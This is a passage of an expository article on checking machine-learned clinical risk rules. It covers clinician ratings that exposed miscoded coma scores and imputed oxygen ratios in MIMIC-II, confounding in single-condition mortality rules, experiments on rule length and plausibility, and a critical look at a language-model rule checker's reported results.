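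One rule in the table covers patients with a heart rate of at least 93, a Glasgow Coma Scale of 8 or below, a blood urea nitrogen of at most 23 and an oxygen ratio of at least 272. The oxygen ratio is the pressure of oxygen in the arterial blood divided by the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, and a low value means that the lungs are working badly. The rule's ΔRank is −43, so if the clinicians' average ranked it 100th out of 126, its empirical risk would rank it 57th. The coma score is probably what worried the clinicians, because the heart rate is only somewhat fast and the urea and oxygen values are mostly unremarkable.

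On the whole, the clinicians and the data agreed. When the team divided the rules into five groups by the clinicians' ranking, the mean empirical risk rose from each group to the next. The team then investigated the most disputed 5% of rules at each end, which made twelve. Four of them show the range of explanations:

| Patients covered | ΔRank | Explanation in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate 93 or more; coma score 8 or less; urea nitrogen 23 or less; oxygen ratio 272 or more | −43 | Miscoded coma scores |
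| Age about 75 or more; coma score 14 or 15; oxygen ratio 224 or more; kidney function code 0 | −48 | Clinicians overestimated the risk of old age |
| Oxygen ratio 342 or more; heart rate 107 or more; urea nitrogen 21 or less | 39 | Missing oxygen ratios filled with the mean |
| Coma score 9 or more; bilirubin 1.5 or more; urea nitrogen 20 or more | 37 | Clinicians underestimated the risk of high urea or bilirubin |

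Ranks are coarse. Fifteen scores between 1 and 5 add up to a whole number from 15 to 75, which allows only 61 possible averages for 126 rules, so many rules must tie. Where many rules have similar risks, a small difference in the average can move a rule by many places. A ΔRank of −43 is a good reason to investigate a rule, but one of −8 may mean nothing. The measure also depends on the rule set, since adding or removing other rules changes the ranks.

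A single rating covers a whole rule, so the researchers cannot tell which condition the clinicians found implausible. The five answers also gave clinicians no way to object to the figures themselves. Some ranges in the table include a heart rate of zero, and some include oxygen ratios above 2,000, several times what is physically possible. A comment box might have revealed such errors sooner.

### The miscoded coma scores

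Gennatas and colleagues found a fault in the database through the rule with the low coma scores. Staff cannot properly assess the responsiveness of intubated patients, who have a tube in the windpipe, usually connected to a ventilator. MIMIC-II listed these patients with the lowest possible coma score. A low score could therefore mean that a patient was deeply unconscious or merely on a ventilator, perhaps sedated after an operation.

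The team confirmed this in two ways. They wrote to the PhysioNet group, which publishes the database, and the group said it had coded intubated patients this way. MIMIC-II did not record who was intubated, so the team also reconstructed the same patients from MIMIC-III, a later release that let them extract this information. Among the 1,236 patients who had a coma score below 8 and were not intubated, 28% died, compared with 19% of the 6,493 intubated patients.

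If all these patients are counted as having low coma scores, 84% of the group is intubated and its mortality is about 20%. The clinicians were judging the risk of comatose patients, while the rule mostly reflected the risk of ventilated ones. The figures show that the code mixed two groups with clearly different risks. They include all such patients, not just those the rule covers, so they do not show how much of the 43 places the miscoding explains.

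A monotonicity constraint would probably not have excluded this rule. In such data, a low coma score can still raise the predicted risk, but by less than it should, and the constraint restricts only the direction of the effect, not its size.

### The missing oxygen ratios

The oxygen ratio had a different fault. It was missing for 54% of patients, and the team had filled the gaps with the mean of the recorded values, 332.60. Two of the disputed rules required a high ratio, with cut-offs just above this mean, at about 342 and 337. For both rules, the clinicians expected a lower risk than the data showed, because a high ratio is a sign of healthy lungs.

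The cut-offs explain the disagreement. Every patient with a missing ratio was assigned a value of 332.60, so a condition such as "ratio above 336.67" excluded all of them. It selected only patients whose ratio had been measured, and staff mostly measure it in patients on ventilators. Of the patients with a recorded ratio, 60.35% were intubated, compared with 5.8% of those without one. A condition that seems to describe good oxygenation was therefore largely a sign of intubation, the hidden confounder.

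To confirm that intubation was the confounder, Gennatas and colleagues split the patients with a ratio above 336.67 by whether they were intubated. Mortality was 4.6% among those who were not, which agrees with the clinicians' low rating, and 13% among those who were. About 60% of the group was intubated, so the average mortality is 0.6 × 13% + 0.4 × 4.6% ≈ 10%, which matches the empirical risk of one of the two rules. The team also predicted intubation in MIMIC-III from the other variables, correctly for 97% of patients. Guessing "not intubated" for everyone would be right for roughly 70%, so the other variables clearly contain information about intubation. The split by intubation is the stronger evidence because it shows that the confounder changes the risk among the patients the rule selects.

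The filled-in values may also have affected the ratings. In five of the six rules whose risk the clinicians overestimated, the median oxygen ratio is exactly 332.6. Many patients in these groups probably had no measurement, and the clinicians saw the replacement value as if it described a typical patient. The team could have found this fault without clinicians, because a chart of the variable would have shown more than half the patients at a single value. Gennatas and colleagues credit Rich Caruana and Sarah Tan with telling them, from earlier work, that filling gaps with the mean can distort the risk near the mean. The miscoded coma scores would have been much harder to see in a chart, because a patient can really have the lowest score.

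Agreement between clinicians and the model can be misleading. Gennatas and colleagues used random forests to find which variables matter most for predicting deaths and which matter most for predicting the clinicians' answers. The oxygen ratio ranked first for both. The clinicians relied on it because it reflects lung function, while the model relied on it because it indicates who is on a ventilator. A rule whose risk is plausible for the wrong reason has a small ΔRank, so nobody investigates it.

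The paper attributes three of the twelve disputed rules to these two faults and treats the other nine as cases where clinicians over- or underestimated a risk. A large ΔRank is therefore not proof of a shortcut.

### The same procedure in children's intensive care

*Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) used the procedure to predict whether a child on a ventilator could do without the breathing tube twelve hours later. RuleFit selected 46 rules from the records of one children's unit. The 25 raters were twelve senior doctors, seven doctors in specialist training, four nurses and two respiratory therapists, and they took a median of 19.9 minutes. Their average ratings followed the empirical figures fairly closely, with an R² of 0.66.

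This team divided ΔRank by the standard deviation of the ratings, so a gap between the rankings counts for more when the raters agreed with each other. Both rankings ran from the lowest chance of success (1) to the highest (46). One rule ranked 43rd by the raters' average but 1st by the data, so its ΔRank is 1 − 43 = −42. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.65 gives about −65, by far the most extreme value in the study. The rule covers children who had been intubated for exactly twelve hours, were slightly less sedated than average, and had no record of being ineligible for a breathing trial some hours earlier. The raters thought such children had a better chance of success than most, but none of those in the training data succeeded.

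Of the cases under this rule, 20% were successes in held-out patients from the same unit and 40% in a second hospital. The zero success rate clearly did not hold for such children in general, and the raters were right to doubt it. Digitale and colleagues suggest that the patient populations differed. Small numbers could also explain the discrepancy, because the study design made successes rare at this point. The study excluded intubations shorter than 24 hours, so a child at hour twelve could count as a success only if the tube came out soon after the 24-hour mark. Clinicians who picture an ordinary patient at hour twelve have no reason to consider this exclusion.

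Gennatas and colleagues proposed that a large disagreement can come from misjudgement by clinicians or from hidden confounders. It can also come from chance or from the way researchers select their patients.

### Reviews by two experts

Rating every rule with a panel is a lot of work, so some teams ask two specialists to review the rules instead. Dipaola, Gatti and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Hybrid Model for 30-Day Syncope Prognosis Prediction in the Emergency Department*, using records of 266 patients who had fainted. The patients came from three hospitals in the Milan area, and 45 had a serious event within 30 days. Software searched the records for rules with up to three conditions, built from 35 yes/no variables. If the presence and absence of a feature count as separate conditions, there are about 55,000 possible rules, and with 45 events many will fit by chance.

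Two syncope specialists, both among the paper's authors, inspected the rules that could affect the model's performance. They rejected rules whose clinical meaning was unclear and cut the rest down to 20 to keep the model simple. They also graded how much each remaining rule should raise or lower the predicted probability (low, medium or high). The final model uses these rules to adjust a prediction from XGBoost.

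Most features in the surviving rules are ones a textbook would list. Fainting during exertion raises the risk, and fainting with nausea or a feeling of warmth lowers it. But the rules also treat another faint within the past year as protective, and its absence as a risk factor. A specialist can explain this, since people who faint repeatedly often do so because of a harmless reflex, but could have explained the opposite result just as easily. The specialists saw the direction of each rule before they judged it, so their approval is weaker evidence than a blind rating would be.

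The AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.81 with the rules. This comparison is biased towards the rules, because the software had found them using data from all 266 patients, including those later used for testing. The specialists' grades did not make the probabilities more realistic, as the average calibration error rose from 0.442 to 0.483 (0 is perfect).

Trojan, Laurenzi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, first asked an expert to write rules for predicting unplanned consultations and hospital admissions. The expert named seven warning signs, such as fever with fatigue, joint pain and cough, or weight gain with shortness of breath. The team tested these signs on data from 214 patients who recorded their symptoms in a smartphone app during treatment. The data included 54 unplanned consultations and admissions, and the signs predicted none of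 them.

A rule learner did somewhat better, with a recall of 19% and a precision of 5%, so 19 out of 20 alarms were false. These figures come from the whole data set, including the records used for learning. The team had already dealt with one group of useless rules. When they entered unreported symptoms as zero, the program produced many rules like "no fever and no cough, so no alarm", so they entered those symptoms as missing instead, and the program ignored them.

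Two oncology experts then reviewed the highest-priority rules. They understood the rules but thought some were triggered too easily, and proposed extra conditions or stricter thresholds. Other rules called for a consultation when the experts thought it was enough to keep monitoring the patient, do a blood test for inflammation or give simple pain relief. Neither a monotonicity constraint nor ΔRank would detect this second kind of objection, because it concerns the recommended action rather than the predicted risk itself.

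Trojan and colleagues conclude that experts are better at correcting learned rules than at writing their own. That is plausible, but the evidence is one expert's list and a set of corrections that the team describes as only potentially improving precision. Adding conditions to a rule also reduces its coverage. The team had marked only 166 of 16,670 diary entries as needing an alarm, so a much narrower rule might cover too few of them to be tested properly.

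## Rules with too few conditions

Medicare, the American public insurance programme, mainly covers people aged 65 and over. If a model has a rule whose only condition is "has Medicare" and the rule predicts a high risk of death, the model has probably learned little more than that old people die more often. A rule with only one condition is suspect because patients who meet the condition may also differ from those who do not in age, illness, treatment or record-keeping. The rule holds none of these fixed, so any such differences affect its empirical risk.

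Suppose that a hospital has 10,000 patients, and that insurance has no effect on anyone's survival:

| | Medicare | Other insurance |
|---|---|---|
| 65 or over | 4,500 patients, 135 deaths (3%) | 500 patients, 15 deaths (3%) |
| Under 65 | 500 patients, 5 deaths (1%) | 4,500 patients, 45 deaths (1%) |
| All | 5,000 patients, 140 deaths (2.8%) | 5,000 patients, 60 deaths (1.2%) |

The odds ratio, a common measure of association, divides the odds of death in one group by the odds in the other:

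(140 / 4,860) / (60 / 4,940) ≈ 2.37

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association, so Medicare seems to more than double the odds of death. Among patients aged 65 or over, however, mortality is 3% with either kind of insurance, so the odds ratio is 1.

Adding an age condition to the rule does not by itself show that the insurance condition is useless. The rule "has Medicare and is 65 or over" has an empirical risk of 3%, above the hospital's average of 2%, and a clinician would find it plausible. A second condition exposes a confounder only if the comparison group also has to meet it, so someone has to compare these patients with others of the same age who have different insurance.

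### A mortality model with one condition per rule

*Rule-Based Models for Risk Estimation and Analysis of In-hospital Mortality* (Haas, Maier and Rothgang, 2021) presents a model built entirely from one-condition rules. In the paper's data, the odds ratio for Medicare was 2.40.

The study used MIMIC-IV, which covers 524,520 cases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019. The patient died in 9,369 of them (1.79%). The researchers turned every diagnosis, prescription, procedure, ward and social characteristic into a yes/no variable, which gave 179,857 variables, and calculated an odds ratio of death for each. They kept as rules the 1,217 variables with the strongest statistical evidence of an association with death. The model averages the odds ratios of all the rules that apply to a patient and predicts a high risk if the average is at least 5.306. When tested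 on data from the same source, it had an AUC of 0.98. A smaller model, with 13 rules about sex, ethnicity, insurance, language and marital status, had an AUC of 0.69.

| Condition | Odds ratio | What it may stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare | 2.40 | Old age |
| Widowed | 2.05 | Old age |
| Single | 0.50 | Youth |
| Ethnicity "unknown" | 4.59 | Being too ill to answer questions |
| Prescription of sodium bicarbonate | 11.54 | Severe illness and a doctor's decision to treat it |
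| Prescription of "0.45 % Sodium Chloride" | 94.94 | Intensive care |
| Prescription of morphine | 856.26 | Palliative care |
| Hepatitis B vaccine | 0.01 | Being a newborn baby |

Haas and colleagues attribute the Medicare rule to age and the morphine rule to palliative care. They also investigated the sodium chloride rule. The data contain two spellings of the same salt solution. The usual spelling, without a space before the percent sign, occurs in 15,180 cases, 22% of which involved intensive care, and has an odds ratio of 2.11. The spelling with a space occurs in only 23 cases, 78% of which involved intensive care. The other explanations in the table are only the most obvious ones, and the study did not examine them.

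Doctors give sodium bicarbonate when a patient's blood has become dangerously acidic, for example in kidney failure or after a cardiac arrest. Patients who receive a drug do worse because of the illness that led to the prescription, which epidemiologists call confounding by indication. The odds ratio alone cannot show whether the illness or the drug caused the worse outcomes. It would fall in a hospital where doctors gave bicarbonate to milder cases.

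The rule for unknown ethnicity raises doubts about the smaller model. Haas and colleagues propose this model as a first assessment, using information that patients can provide themselves. But staff enter "unknown" when they do not have a patient's ethnicity, and this rule has the highest odds ratio of the 13.

The paper illustrates the full model with a fictional patient. She is a single, English-speaking Black woman with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. She has acidosis, passes little or no urine, and receives sodium bicarbonate and furosemide, a drug that increases urine output. Her nine odds ratios average 5.328, just above the threshold. Without the bicarbonate rule, the average is 4.55 and the model classifies her as low-risk. The bicarbonate prescription therefore determines her classification, although the model already counts the acidosis that presumably led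 to it.

Averaging also distorts the effect of weaker risk factors. If the same woman were married, no rule about marital status would apply and her average would be 5.93. If she were widowed, her average would fall to 5.50, so her predicted risk would be lower even though the model's rule for widowhood associates it with twice the odds of death.

Haas and colleagues acknowledge that their rules are only correlations. They did not try rules with more than one condition because the model already performed well and because single conditions let a reader analyse each variable in isolation. The second reason is weak, since an odds ratio calculated in isolation still includes the influence of everything associated with the variable. However, the 179,857 variables form about 16 billion pairs, and with 9,369 deaths, many pairs would look dangerous by chance if longer rules were allowed.

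### BMI above 25, predict diabetes

A single condition can also be too weak to support a rule's conclusion, even without a confounder. *Rethinking Explainable Disease Prediction* (Shao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Reflective Cognitive Architecture (RCA), in which language models write, check and apply rules. One of RCA's prompts gives "BMI greater than 25, predict diabetes" as an example of a rule to delete. A body mass index (BMI) of 25 or more counts as overweight.

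The paper's appendix summarises the diabetes data in enough detail to check the rule. It lists patients by number of pregnancies, and these counts add up to 1,081 patients without diabetes and 580 with it, so 34.9% of the 1,661 have diabetes. (The paper says that it used a subset of 415 cases, so the summary evidently describes a larger set.) Among patients without diabetes, the 25th percentile of BMI is 25.40, which means that about three quarters are above 25. Among those with diabetes, even the 5th percentile is 26.38, so at least 95% are above 25. The number of patients who meet the condition is therefore roughly:

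With diabetes: 0.95 × 580 = 551

Without diabetes: 0.75 × 1,081 ≈ 811

Share with diabetes: 551 / (551 + 811) ≈ 40%

The BMI condition raises the probability of diabetes from 35% to only about 40%. Even if every patient with diabetes met it, that probability would be 42%. As a prediction, the rule is wrong for about 811 of the 1,362 patients it covers. Its overall accuracy is 49%, compared with 65% for predicting that nobody has diabetes. A monotonicity constraint would not exclude the rule, because it correctly links higher BMI to a higher risk of diabetes.

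Adding "age above 37" makes the rule more selective. About 25% of the patients without diabetes are older than 37, compared with roughly 47% of those with it. If BMI and age are unrelated within each group, about 259 patients with diabetes and 203 without it meet both conditions, and the share with diabetes rises to 56%. These figures are estimates because the summary describes each variable separately.

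Coverage falls from 82% to 28%, and the rule now misses more than half of the patients with diabetes. The remaining group is also older, so anything else that comes with age, such as a longer medical history, has more influence on its risk. The estimate is less precise as well. The standard error of an empirical risk p among n patients is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

so the 95% margin of error grows from about 2.6 percentage points to 4.5. In practice the uncertainty is larger still, because a program that tries many conditions and keeps the best one tends to pick a condition that was partly lucky.

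Whether 40% is too low depends on what the rule is for. *Decision Support Through Subgroup Discovery* (2004) discusses a rule with the conditions "BMI above 25" and "age above 63", which general practitioners can use to select patients for coronary heart disease screening. A false alarm in screening leads to another test, not to a diagnosis. The BMI rule for diabetes could also be used for screening and would reach at least 95% of the cases, but it would send 82% of all patients for testing.

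### One condition in a sum and one condition as a verdict

Doctors have long used scores made entirely of one-condition items, such as CHADS₂ and GRACE. GRACE estimates the risk of death or a further heart attack within six months of an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or unstable angina). *Machine learning models’ assessment* (Sousa, Paredes and colleagues, 2024) lists 91 points for age over 80, 43 for a cardiac arrest on admission and 64 for Killip class IV, the worst of four grades of heart failure, out of a maximum of 383. Killip class IV is a grave sign, but a patient's youth and good kidney function can offset it in the total.

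When developers fit all the weights in a sum together, as RuleFit does, a one-condition item is less prone to confounding than a rule used alone. In the invented hospital above, a model with both age and insurance would give insurance a weight of zero. The mortality model lacks this protection because it calculates each odds ratio separately before averaging them. But joint fitting can only adjust for what is in the records, so it did not correct the asthma pattern in the pneumonia models.

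A rule such as "if Killip class is IV, predict death" bases its prediction on a single condition. Sousa and colleagues tested a model that starts from such rules. A second model uses all of a patient's risk factors to estimate which rules are likely to be right for that patient, and only those rules are accepted. The model predicts death if at least half of the accepted rules do. Whether a short rule is used therefore depends on further conditions, but these are inside the second model, so someone reading the rules does not see them.

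Sousa and colleagues tested this approach on data from 1,544 patients in Coimbra, Portugal. The voting rules identified 73.4% of the patients who died and 76.6% of those who survived, while GRACE identified 84.0% and 62.1%. The rules did slightly better on the study's main measure, the geometric mean of the two percentages (74.7% against 72.1%). However, out of 150 patients who died, the rules would miss about 40 and GRACE about 24, and Sousa and colleagues say that missing such patients is usually the worse error.

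### Problems with a fixed minimum

A single finding can be strong evidence, so the simple safeguard of deleting every rule with fewer than two or three conditions would also delete some useful rules. In the same diabetes data, the 95th percentile of glucose among patients without diabetes is 157, so about 54 of them have a higher value. Among patients with diabetes, 157 lies between the median (142) and the 75th percentile (168), so between 145 and 290 of them exceed it. This means that 73% to 84% of patients with glucose above 157 have diabetes, compared with an estimated 56% for BMI and age combined. Such a (strong) association is expected, because doctors diagnose diabetes from blood glucose.

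A rule can also meet the minimum with conditions that exclude almost no one. "BMI above 25 and age above 20" has two conditions, but at least 95% of the patients in each group are 21 or older, so it covers almost the same people as "BMI above 25" alone. The count is also ambiguous, because a program may store "heart rate between 60 and 100" as one condition or two.

Long rules can have the same faults as short ones. The rule that led Gennatas and colleagues to the miscoded coma scores had four conditions, and the most disputed rule in the study of children's breathing tubes had three. Adding "age below 60" to the asthma rule would not have shown who went to intensive care, and the rule would have been based on fewer patients. If doctors sent younger asthmatic patients to intensive care more readily, the longer rule would have made asthma look more protective.

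### Rule length and plausibility

Clinicians may find longer rules more convincing. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) describes a 1993 experiment by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules because they were too short. The experts preferred explanations from a naive Bayes model, which showed a weight for every variable, grouped into evidence for and against the prediction. They seem to have objected to the rules because they left out information the experts would normally consider. Confounding is unlikely to have been their concern, since naive Bayes calculates each variable's contribution separately, without adjusting for the others.

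Rules are short partly because of how software builds them. Most programs add one condition at a time and favour conditions that quickly exclude cases without the outcome. In 2014, Stecher, Janssen and Fürnkranz introduced an alternative that favours conditions which keep as many cases with the outcome as possible. This produces longer rules, but they don't necessarily cover fewer cases. In a standard data set on mushrooms, the usual method found the rule "smells foul, so poisonous", which covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. The alternative found a rule with five conditions that covers 2,192 poisonous mushrooms, also without error.

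The same three researchers returned to the question in *Shorter Rules Are Better, Aren't They?* (2016), and *Towards Interpretable Rule Learning* (Fürnkranz, 2024) shows examples from that work. For strokes caused by blocked blood vessels, the usual method produced rules that used fibrinogen, a clotting protein, and the Barthel index, a measure of how well a person manages everyday activities such as eating and walking. The alternative method's rules also used age, diastolic blood pressure and cholesterol. A poor Barthel index is often a result of a stroke, and the additional conditions do not correct that, although a doctor would recognise them as risk factors and probably trust the longer rules more.

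Fürnkranz and colleagues used paid online workers to test whether a rule's length affects how plausible people find it. In the first experiment, 258 participants compared 158 pairs of rules about traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, films and mushrooms. The rules in each pair mostly covered similar numbers of cases with similar accuracy but differed in length. They measured the link between length and preference with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation from −1 to 1. Participants tended to prefer longer rules for mushrooms (0.37) and cities (0.20), but the link was not significant for traffic (0.05) or films (−0.01).

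Some of this preference may come from misreading "and". A second group first had to pass a quiz on the word's logical meaning. In that group, 31% of participants failed the quiz for cities and 44% failed the one for mushrooms, compared with 11% and 13% in the first experiment. Among those who passed, the correlation disappeared for cities (−0.03) but remained for mushrooms (0.28).

In a third experiment, participants saw how many films each rule covered and what percentage of them it classified correctly. In one pair, for example, one rule was correct for 518 of 995 films (52%) and the other for 29 of 55 (53%). Plausibility rose with the percentage (τ = 0.24) but was not significantly correlated with the number of films (τ = −0.08). Adding conditions to a rule often means it covers fewer cases but classifies a higher percentage of them correctly, so reviewers who react this way would favour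 rules that fit noise.

All of these participants were laypeople, and none of the four topics was medical. The neurologists who rated dementia rules for Pazzani and colleagues cared less about a rule's length than about whether its conditions were medically implausible.

No study appears to have validated a minimum number of conditions, though researchers have proposed upper limits. Huysmans and colleagues, for example, found in 2011 that people answered questions about larger models more slowly and less accurately, and suggested limiting model size. To validate a minimum, researchers would have to compare how much performance rules with one, two and three conditions lose in a shifted test. Until someone does, developers can treat a single condition as a reason to recalculate the association within age groups, wards or levels of severity, as in the Medicare example, and check whether it persists.

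## Using language models to check rules

The fifteen clinicians in the intensive-care study spent a total of about ten hours reviewing 126 rules. A language model can review that many in minutes, and developers can repeat the check whenever the rules change. RCA, the system whose prompts ban the BMI rule for diabetes, uses only a language model for this check.

### How RCA writes and checks rules

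RCA turns each patient's record into a short text, for example "D-dimer is 3.16, no chemotherapy". It also summarises the training data separately for patients with and without the disease, giving the mean and five percentiles of each numeric variable and the number of patients in each category.

Language models then do three jobs in a cycle. The predictor gets one patient's text, the current rules and the summary, and gives a prediction with a short explanation. The reviser gets up to 25 patients for whom the predictor was wrong, with their true outcomes, and rewrites the rules to avoid such errors. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the training patients), the checker gets the rules and the summary but no individual patients. It deletes rules that seem wrong or too specific and makes others more general. The next epoch starts from the remaining rules.

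Shao and colleagues ran 15 epochs on data about diabetes and blood clots caused by catheters in cancer patients, and 25 epochs on data about heart disease. They built one version with the language model Qwen2.5-72B and another with GPT-4.1. Each version uses one model for all three jobs, so the checker has the same gaps in medical knowledge as the reviser.

A pattern can influence predictions even after the checker deletes the rule describing it, because the prompt allows the predictor to go beyond the rules and the predictor always has the data summary. If a summary showed that asthma was rarer among pneumonia patients who died, the predictor could treat asthma as protective without any rule about it.

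### One explanation for two faults

The checker's prompt contains an example of a bad rule for each disease. The heart disease example predicts no heart disease for patients with diabetes and a blood pressure above 160. This is obviously backwards, since diabetes and high blood pressure both raise the risk. But the reason given in the prompt is that nobody can predict heart disease from blood pressure and diabetes alone.

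Rejecting the rule for having too few features gives the wrong verdict on similar rules. If the rule predicted heart disease instead, its direction would be right, but by this reasoning the checker should still delete it because it has only two conditions. If the rule still predicted no heart disease but had two more conditions, such as smoking and an age above 70, it would be even less plausible, yet the objection would no longer apply.

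The example for catheter-related clots has the same problem. Its rule predicts no clot for patients with a BMI between 10 and 50 and a previous clot of this kind. Almost every adult has a BMI in that range, so the rule effectively depends only on the previous clot, which normally raises the risk. Again, the prompt's only criticism is that these two features are not enough.

A capable model may detect without help that a rule has the wrong direction. But the checker returns only the rules it keeps, so its output does not show which fault led to each deletion.

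The predictor's prompt for heart disease includes a patient who nearly fits the banned rule. He is 35, has diabetes, a blood pressure of 159 and a cholesterol level of 261, and his record lists no heart disease. The sample explanation in the prompt is that good treatment or lifestyle changes, neither of them recorded, may have reduced his risk. It does not mention his age, which is the simplest explanation. A model that learns from this example to explain away any contradiction could also justify the asthma rule.

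The checker's prompt also bans rules that use extreme values as evidence, and the data summary helps identify those values. One patient in the clot data had a platelet count of 2,300 and a haemoglobin of 1,350, both about ten times the average. RCA flagged the values as probable data-entry errors and correctly predicted no clot. But a summary reveals only unusual values, so this check would probably have missed the miscoded coma scores in MIMIC-II.

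### A clinical cut-off replaced by a percentile

D-dimer is a protein fragment that enters the blood when a clot dissolves. Doctors measure it mainly to rule out clots, because a level below about 0.50 mg/L makes a clot unlikely. Shao and colleagues use the D-dimer test to explain how the check works.

In one example, a rule classifies cancer patients on chemotherapy with a central catheter as at high risk of a clot if their D-dimer is above 0.50. The rule fails on a patient with a D-dimer of 0.58 who had no clot. The reviser then proposes a rule that fits little more than this one patient. It predicts no clot if D-dimer is between 0.4 and 0.6 and the granulocyte-to-lymphocyte ratio, a sign of inflammation, is between 0.9 and 1.0.

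The checker compares this rule with the summary. Among training patients without a clot, the 75th percentile of D-dimer is 1.12, and the inflammation ratio is typically between 0.86 and 2.63. The checker therefore writes a broader rule: patients with a ratio in that range and a D-dimer below 1.12 are less likely to have a clot, even during chemotherapy.

The checker was right to reject the narrow rule, but the percentile does not justify the new cut-off. It shows only that three quarters of the patients without a clot are below 1.12. The example leaves out how many patients with a clot are also below 1.12, which determines whether a low value is reassuring. The data set has 283 patients without a clot and 32 with one. About 212 of the 283 would be below the cut-off. If 16 of the 32 were too, the risk below the cut-off would be 16/228, or 7%, compared with 10% overall. It would be true that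 a clot is "less likely" below the cut-off, but a doctor who relied on the rule would miss half of the clots.

A higher cut-off may still be reasonable for these patients, because cancer itself can raise D-dimer. But treatment could also produce a higher cut-off. If the hospital gave blood thinners to catheter patients with a high D-dimer, fewer of them would develop clots. High values would then become more common among patients without a clot, and the 75th percentile would rise. The checker would raise the cut-off to match, and the rule would be dangerous in a hospital that did not give these drugs. None of the 17 variables in the data shows whether a patient received blood thinners.

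The same problem arises with any shortcut in the training data, because the summary describes the same patients RCA learned the rule from. For the asthma rule, the summary would confirm that asthmatic patients died less often. When clinical expectation and data conflicted, Gennatas and colleagues treated the conflict as a reason to investigate. In RCA's example, the checker removes the conflict by replacing the clinical figure with one from the data.

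The paper's final rules do not include the cut-off of 1.12. They predict a clot if the patient has enough other moderate risk factors, such as chemotherapy. One is enough if D-dimer is at least 2.0, two if it is between 1.0 and 1.99, and three if it is lower.

### Results with and without the check

Shao and colleagues removed the data summary, the rule rewriting and the check one at a time to find out what each contributes. The table shows accuracy, with the Matthews correlation coefficient in brackets.

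| Data and base model | Full system | No summary | No rewriting | No check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catheter clots, Qwen | 77.8% (0.174) | 58.7% (−0.070) | 57.1% (0.151) | 60.3% (0.169) |
| Catheter clots, GPT-4.1 | 87.3% (0.137) | 65.1% (0.082) | 71.4% (−0.002) | 79.4% (0.052) |
| Diabetes, Qwen | 78.3% (0.541) | 77.1% (0.493) | 72.3% (0.442) | 73.5% (0.417) |
| Diabetes, GPT-4.1 | 74.7% (0.424) | 72.3% (0.386) | 68.7% (0.322) | 73.5% (0.423) |
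| Heart disease, Qwen | 56.5% (0.055) | 35.2% (−0.048) | 35.8% (−0.100) | 36.3% (−0.035) |
| Heart disease, GPT-4.1 | 74.6% (0.149) | 53.4% (−0.036) | 34.7% (−0.113) | 46.6% (−0.092) |

Accuracy was higher with the check in all six comparisons, by 1.2 to 28 percentage points. The Matthews coefficient was also higher in all six, though by less than 0.01 in two of them.

The paper also reports the F1 score, which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). It lists one improvement without the check, from 0.129 to 0.320 for Qwen on heart disease, but 0.129 is probably a misprint. The accuracy and Matthews coefficient in the same row as 0.129 imply an F1 score of about 0.32, so removing the check probably made almost no difference here.

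Together, the three measures are precise enough to recover the patient counts behind most of the results. For example, the Qwen version made 14 errors on the 63 test patients in the clot data. An F1 score of 0.2222 then requires two true positives, and the Matthews coefficient of 0.1739 fits only if 4 of the 63 patients had a clot. The same calculation gives 42 cases among 193 patients for heart disease and 29 among 83 for diabetes.

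| Data and base model | With the check | Without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Catheter clots, Qwen | 2 of 4 found, 12 false alarms | 3 of 4 found, 24 false alarms |
| Catheter clots, GPT-4.1 | 1 of 4 found, 5 false alarms | 1 of 4 found, 10 false alarms |
| Heart disease, Qwen | 20 of 42 found, 62 false alarms | 29 of 42 found, 110 false alarms |
| Heart disease, GPT-4.1 | 10 of 42 found, 17 false alarms | 17 of 42 found, 78 false alarms |
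| Diabetes, Qwen | 22 of 29 found, 11 false alarms | 18 of 29 found, 11 false alarms |

For clots and heart disease, the versions with the check predicted disease much less often. They raised fewer false alarms, but in three of the four comparisons they also missed more patients who had the disease. When a disease is rare, predicting it less often tends to raise accuracy even if more cases are missed. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to patients with and without the disease, was 64.8% for Qwen on the clot data with the check and 67.2% without it. That difference is due to one patient with a clot, so it is not evidence against the check, but the higher accuracy is not strong evidence for it either.

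A system that always answered "no" would have been right for 59 of the 63 test patients in the clot data, or 93.7%, compared with 87.3% for RCA's better version. Since 32 of all 315 patients had a clot, a test set of this size would have about six cases on average, and "no" would still be right for about 90% of patients. For heart disease, always answering "no" would score 78.2%, compared with RCA's 74.6%. Shao and colleagues also tested RCA on a larger set of clot data, where the scores are consistent with 116 cases among 1,051 test patients. Always answering "no" would score 89.0% there, compared with RCA's best score of 83.4%.

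RCA's Matthews coefficients are above zero, but on the heart disease data even CatBoost, a strong boosted-tree method, reached only 0.018. The variables in that dataset may contain almost no information about the outcome. If so, this part of the experiment mainly measures how often each version predicts disease.

Diabetes is the only one of the three main data sets on which RCA clearly beats always answering "no", by 78.3% to 65.1%. Its source, a public table, has the same eight variables as a widely used data set on 768 women of Pima heritage. RCA's summary alone includes 1,661 patients, so if the table is an enlarged copy of that data set, it must contain many women more than once. The paper does not mention checking for duplicates. If copies of the same record were in both the training and test data, every version would look better than it is.

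Removing the whole check also doesn't show what deleting a particular rule, such as the blood pressure rule, would do. Without the checker, the reviser starts each epoch from a different list, so after 15 or 25 epochs the two rule sets can differ in every rule and every cut-off.

Shao and colleagues tested robustness by damaging the clot data in three ways. With the inflammation ratio left out, the GPT-4.1 version was 65.1% accurate and found three of the four clots. With 10% of the values deleted, it was 88.9% accurate and found one. With outliers added, it was 82.5% accurate and found two. Its accuracy on the intact data was 87.3%. Deleting values is unlikely to have improved accuracy, so chance probably explains much of the variation. The patients and their treatment stayed the same, so these tests could not have exposed a shortcut based on treatment. None of the paper's tests used patients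 identified as coming from another hospital.

### Checklists with a plausibility review

*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) presents AgentScore, a system that checks rules for medical plausibility separately from checking them against the data. It builds checklists of up to six rules. Each rule that applies adds one point, and patients whose total reaches a cut-off count as high-risk.

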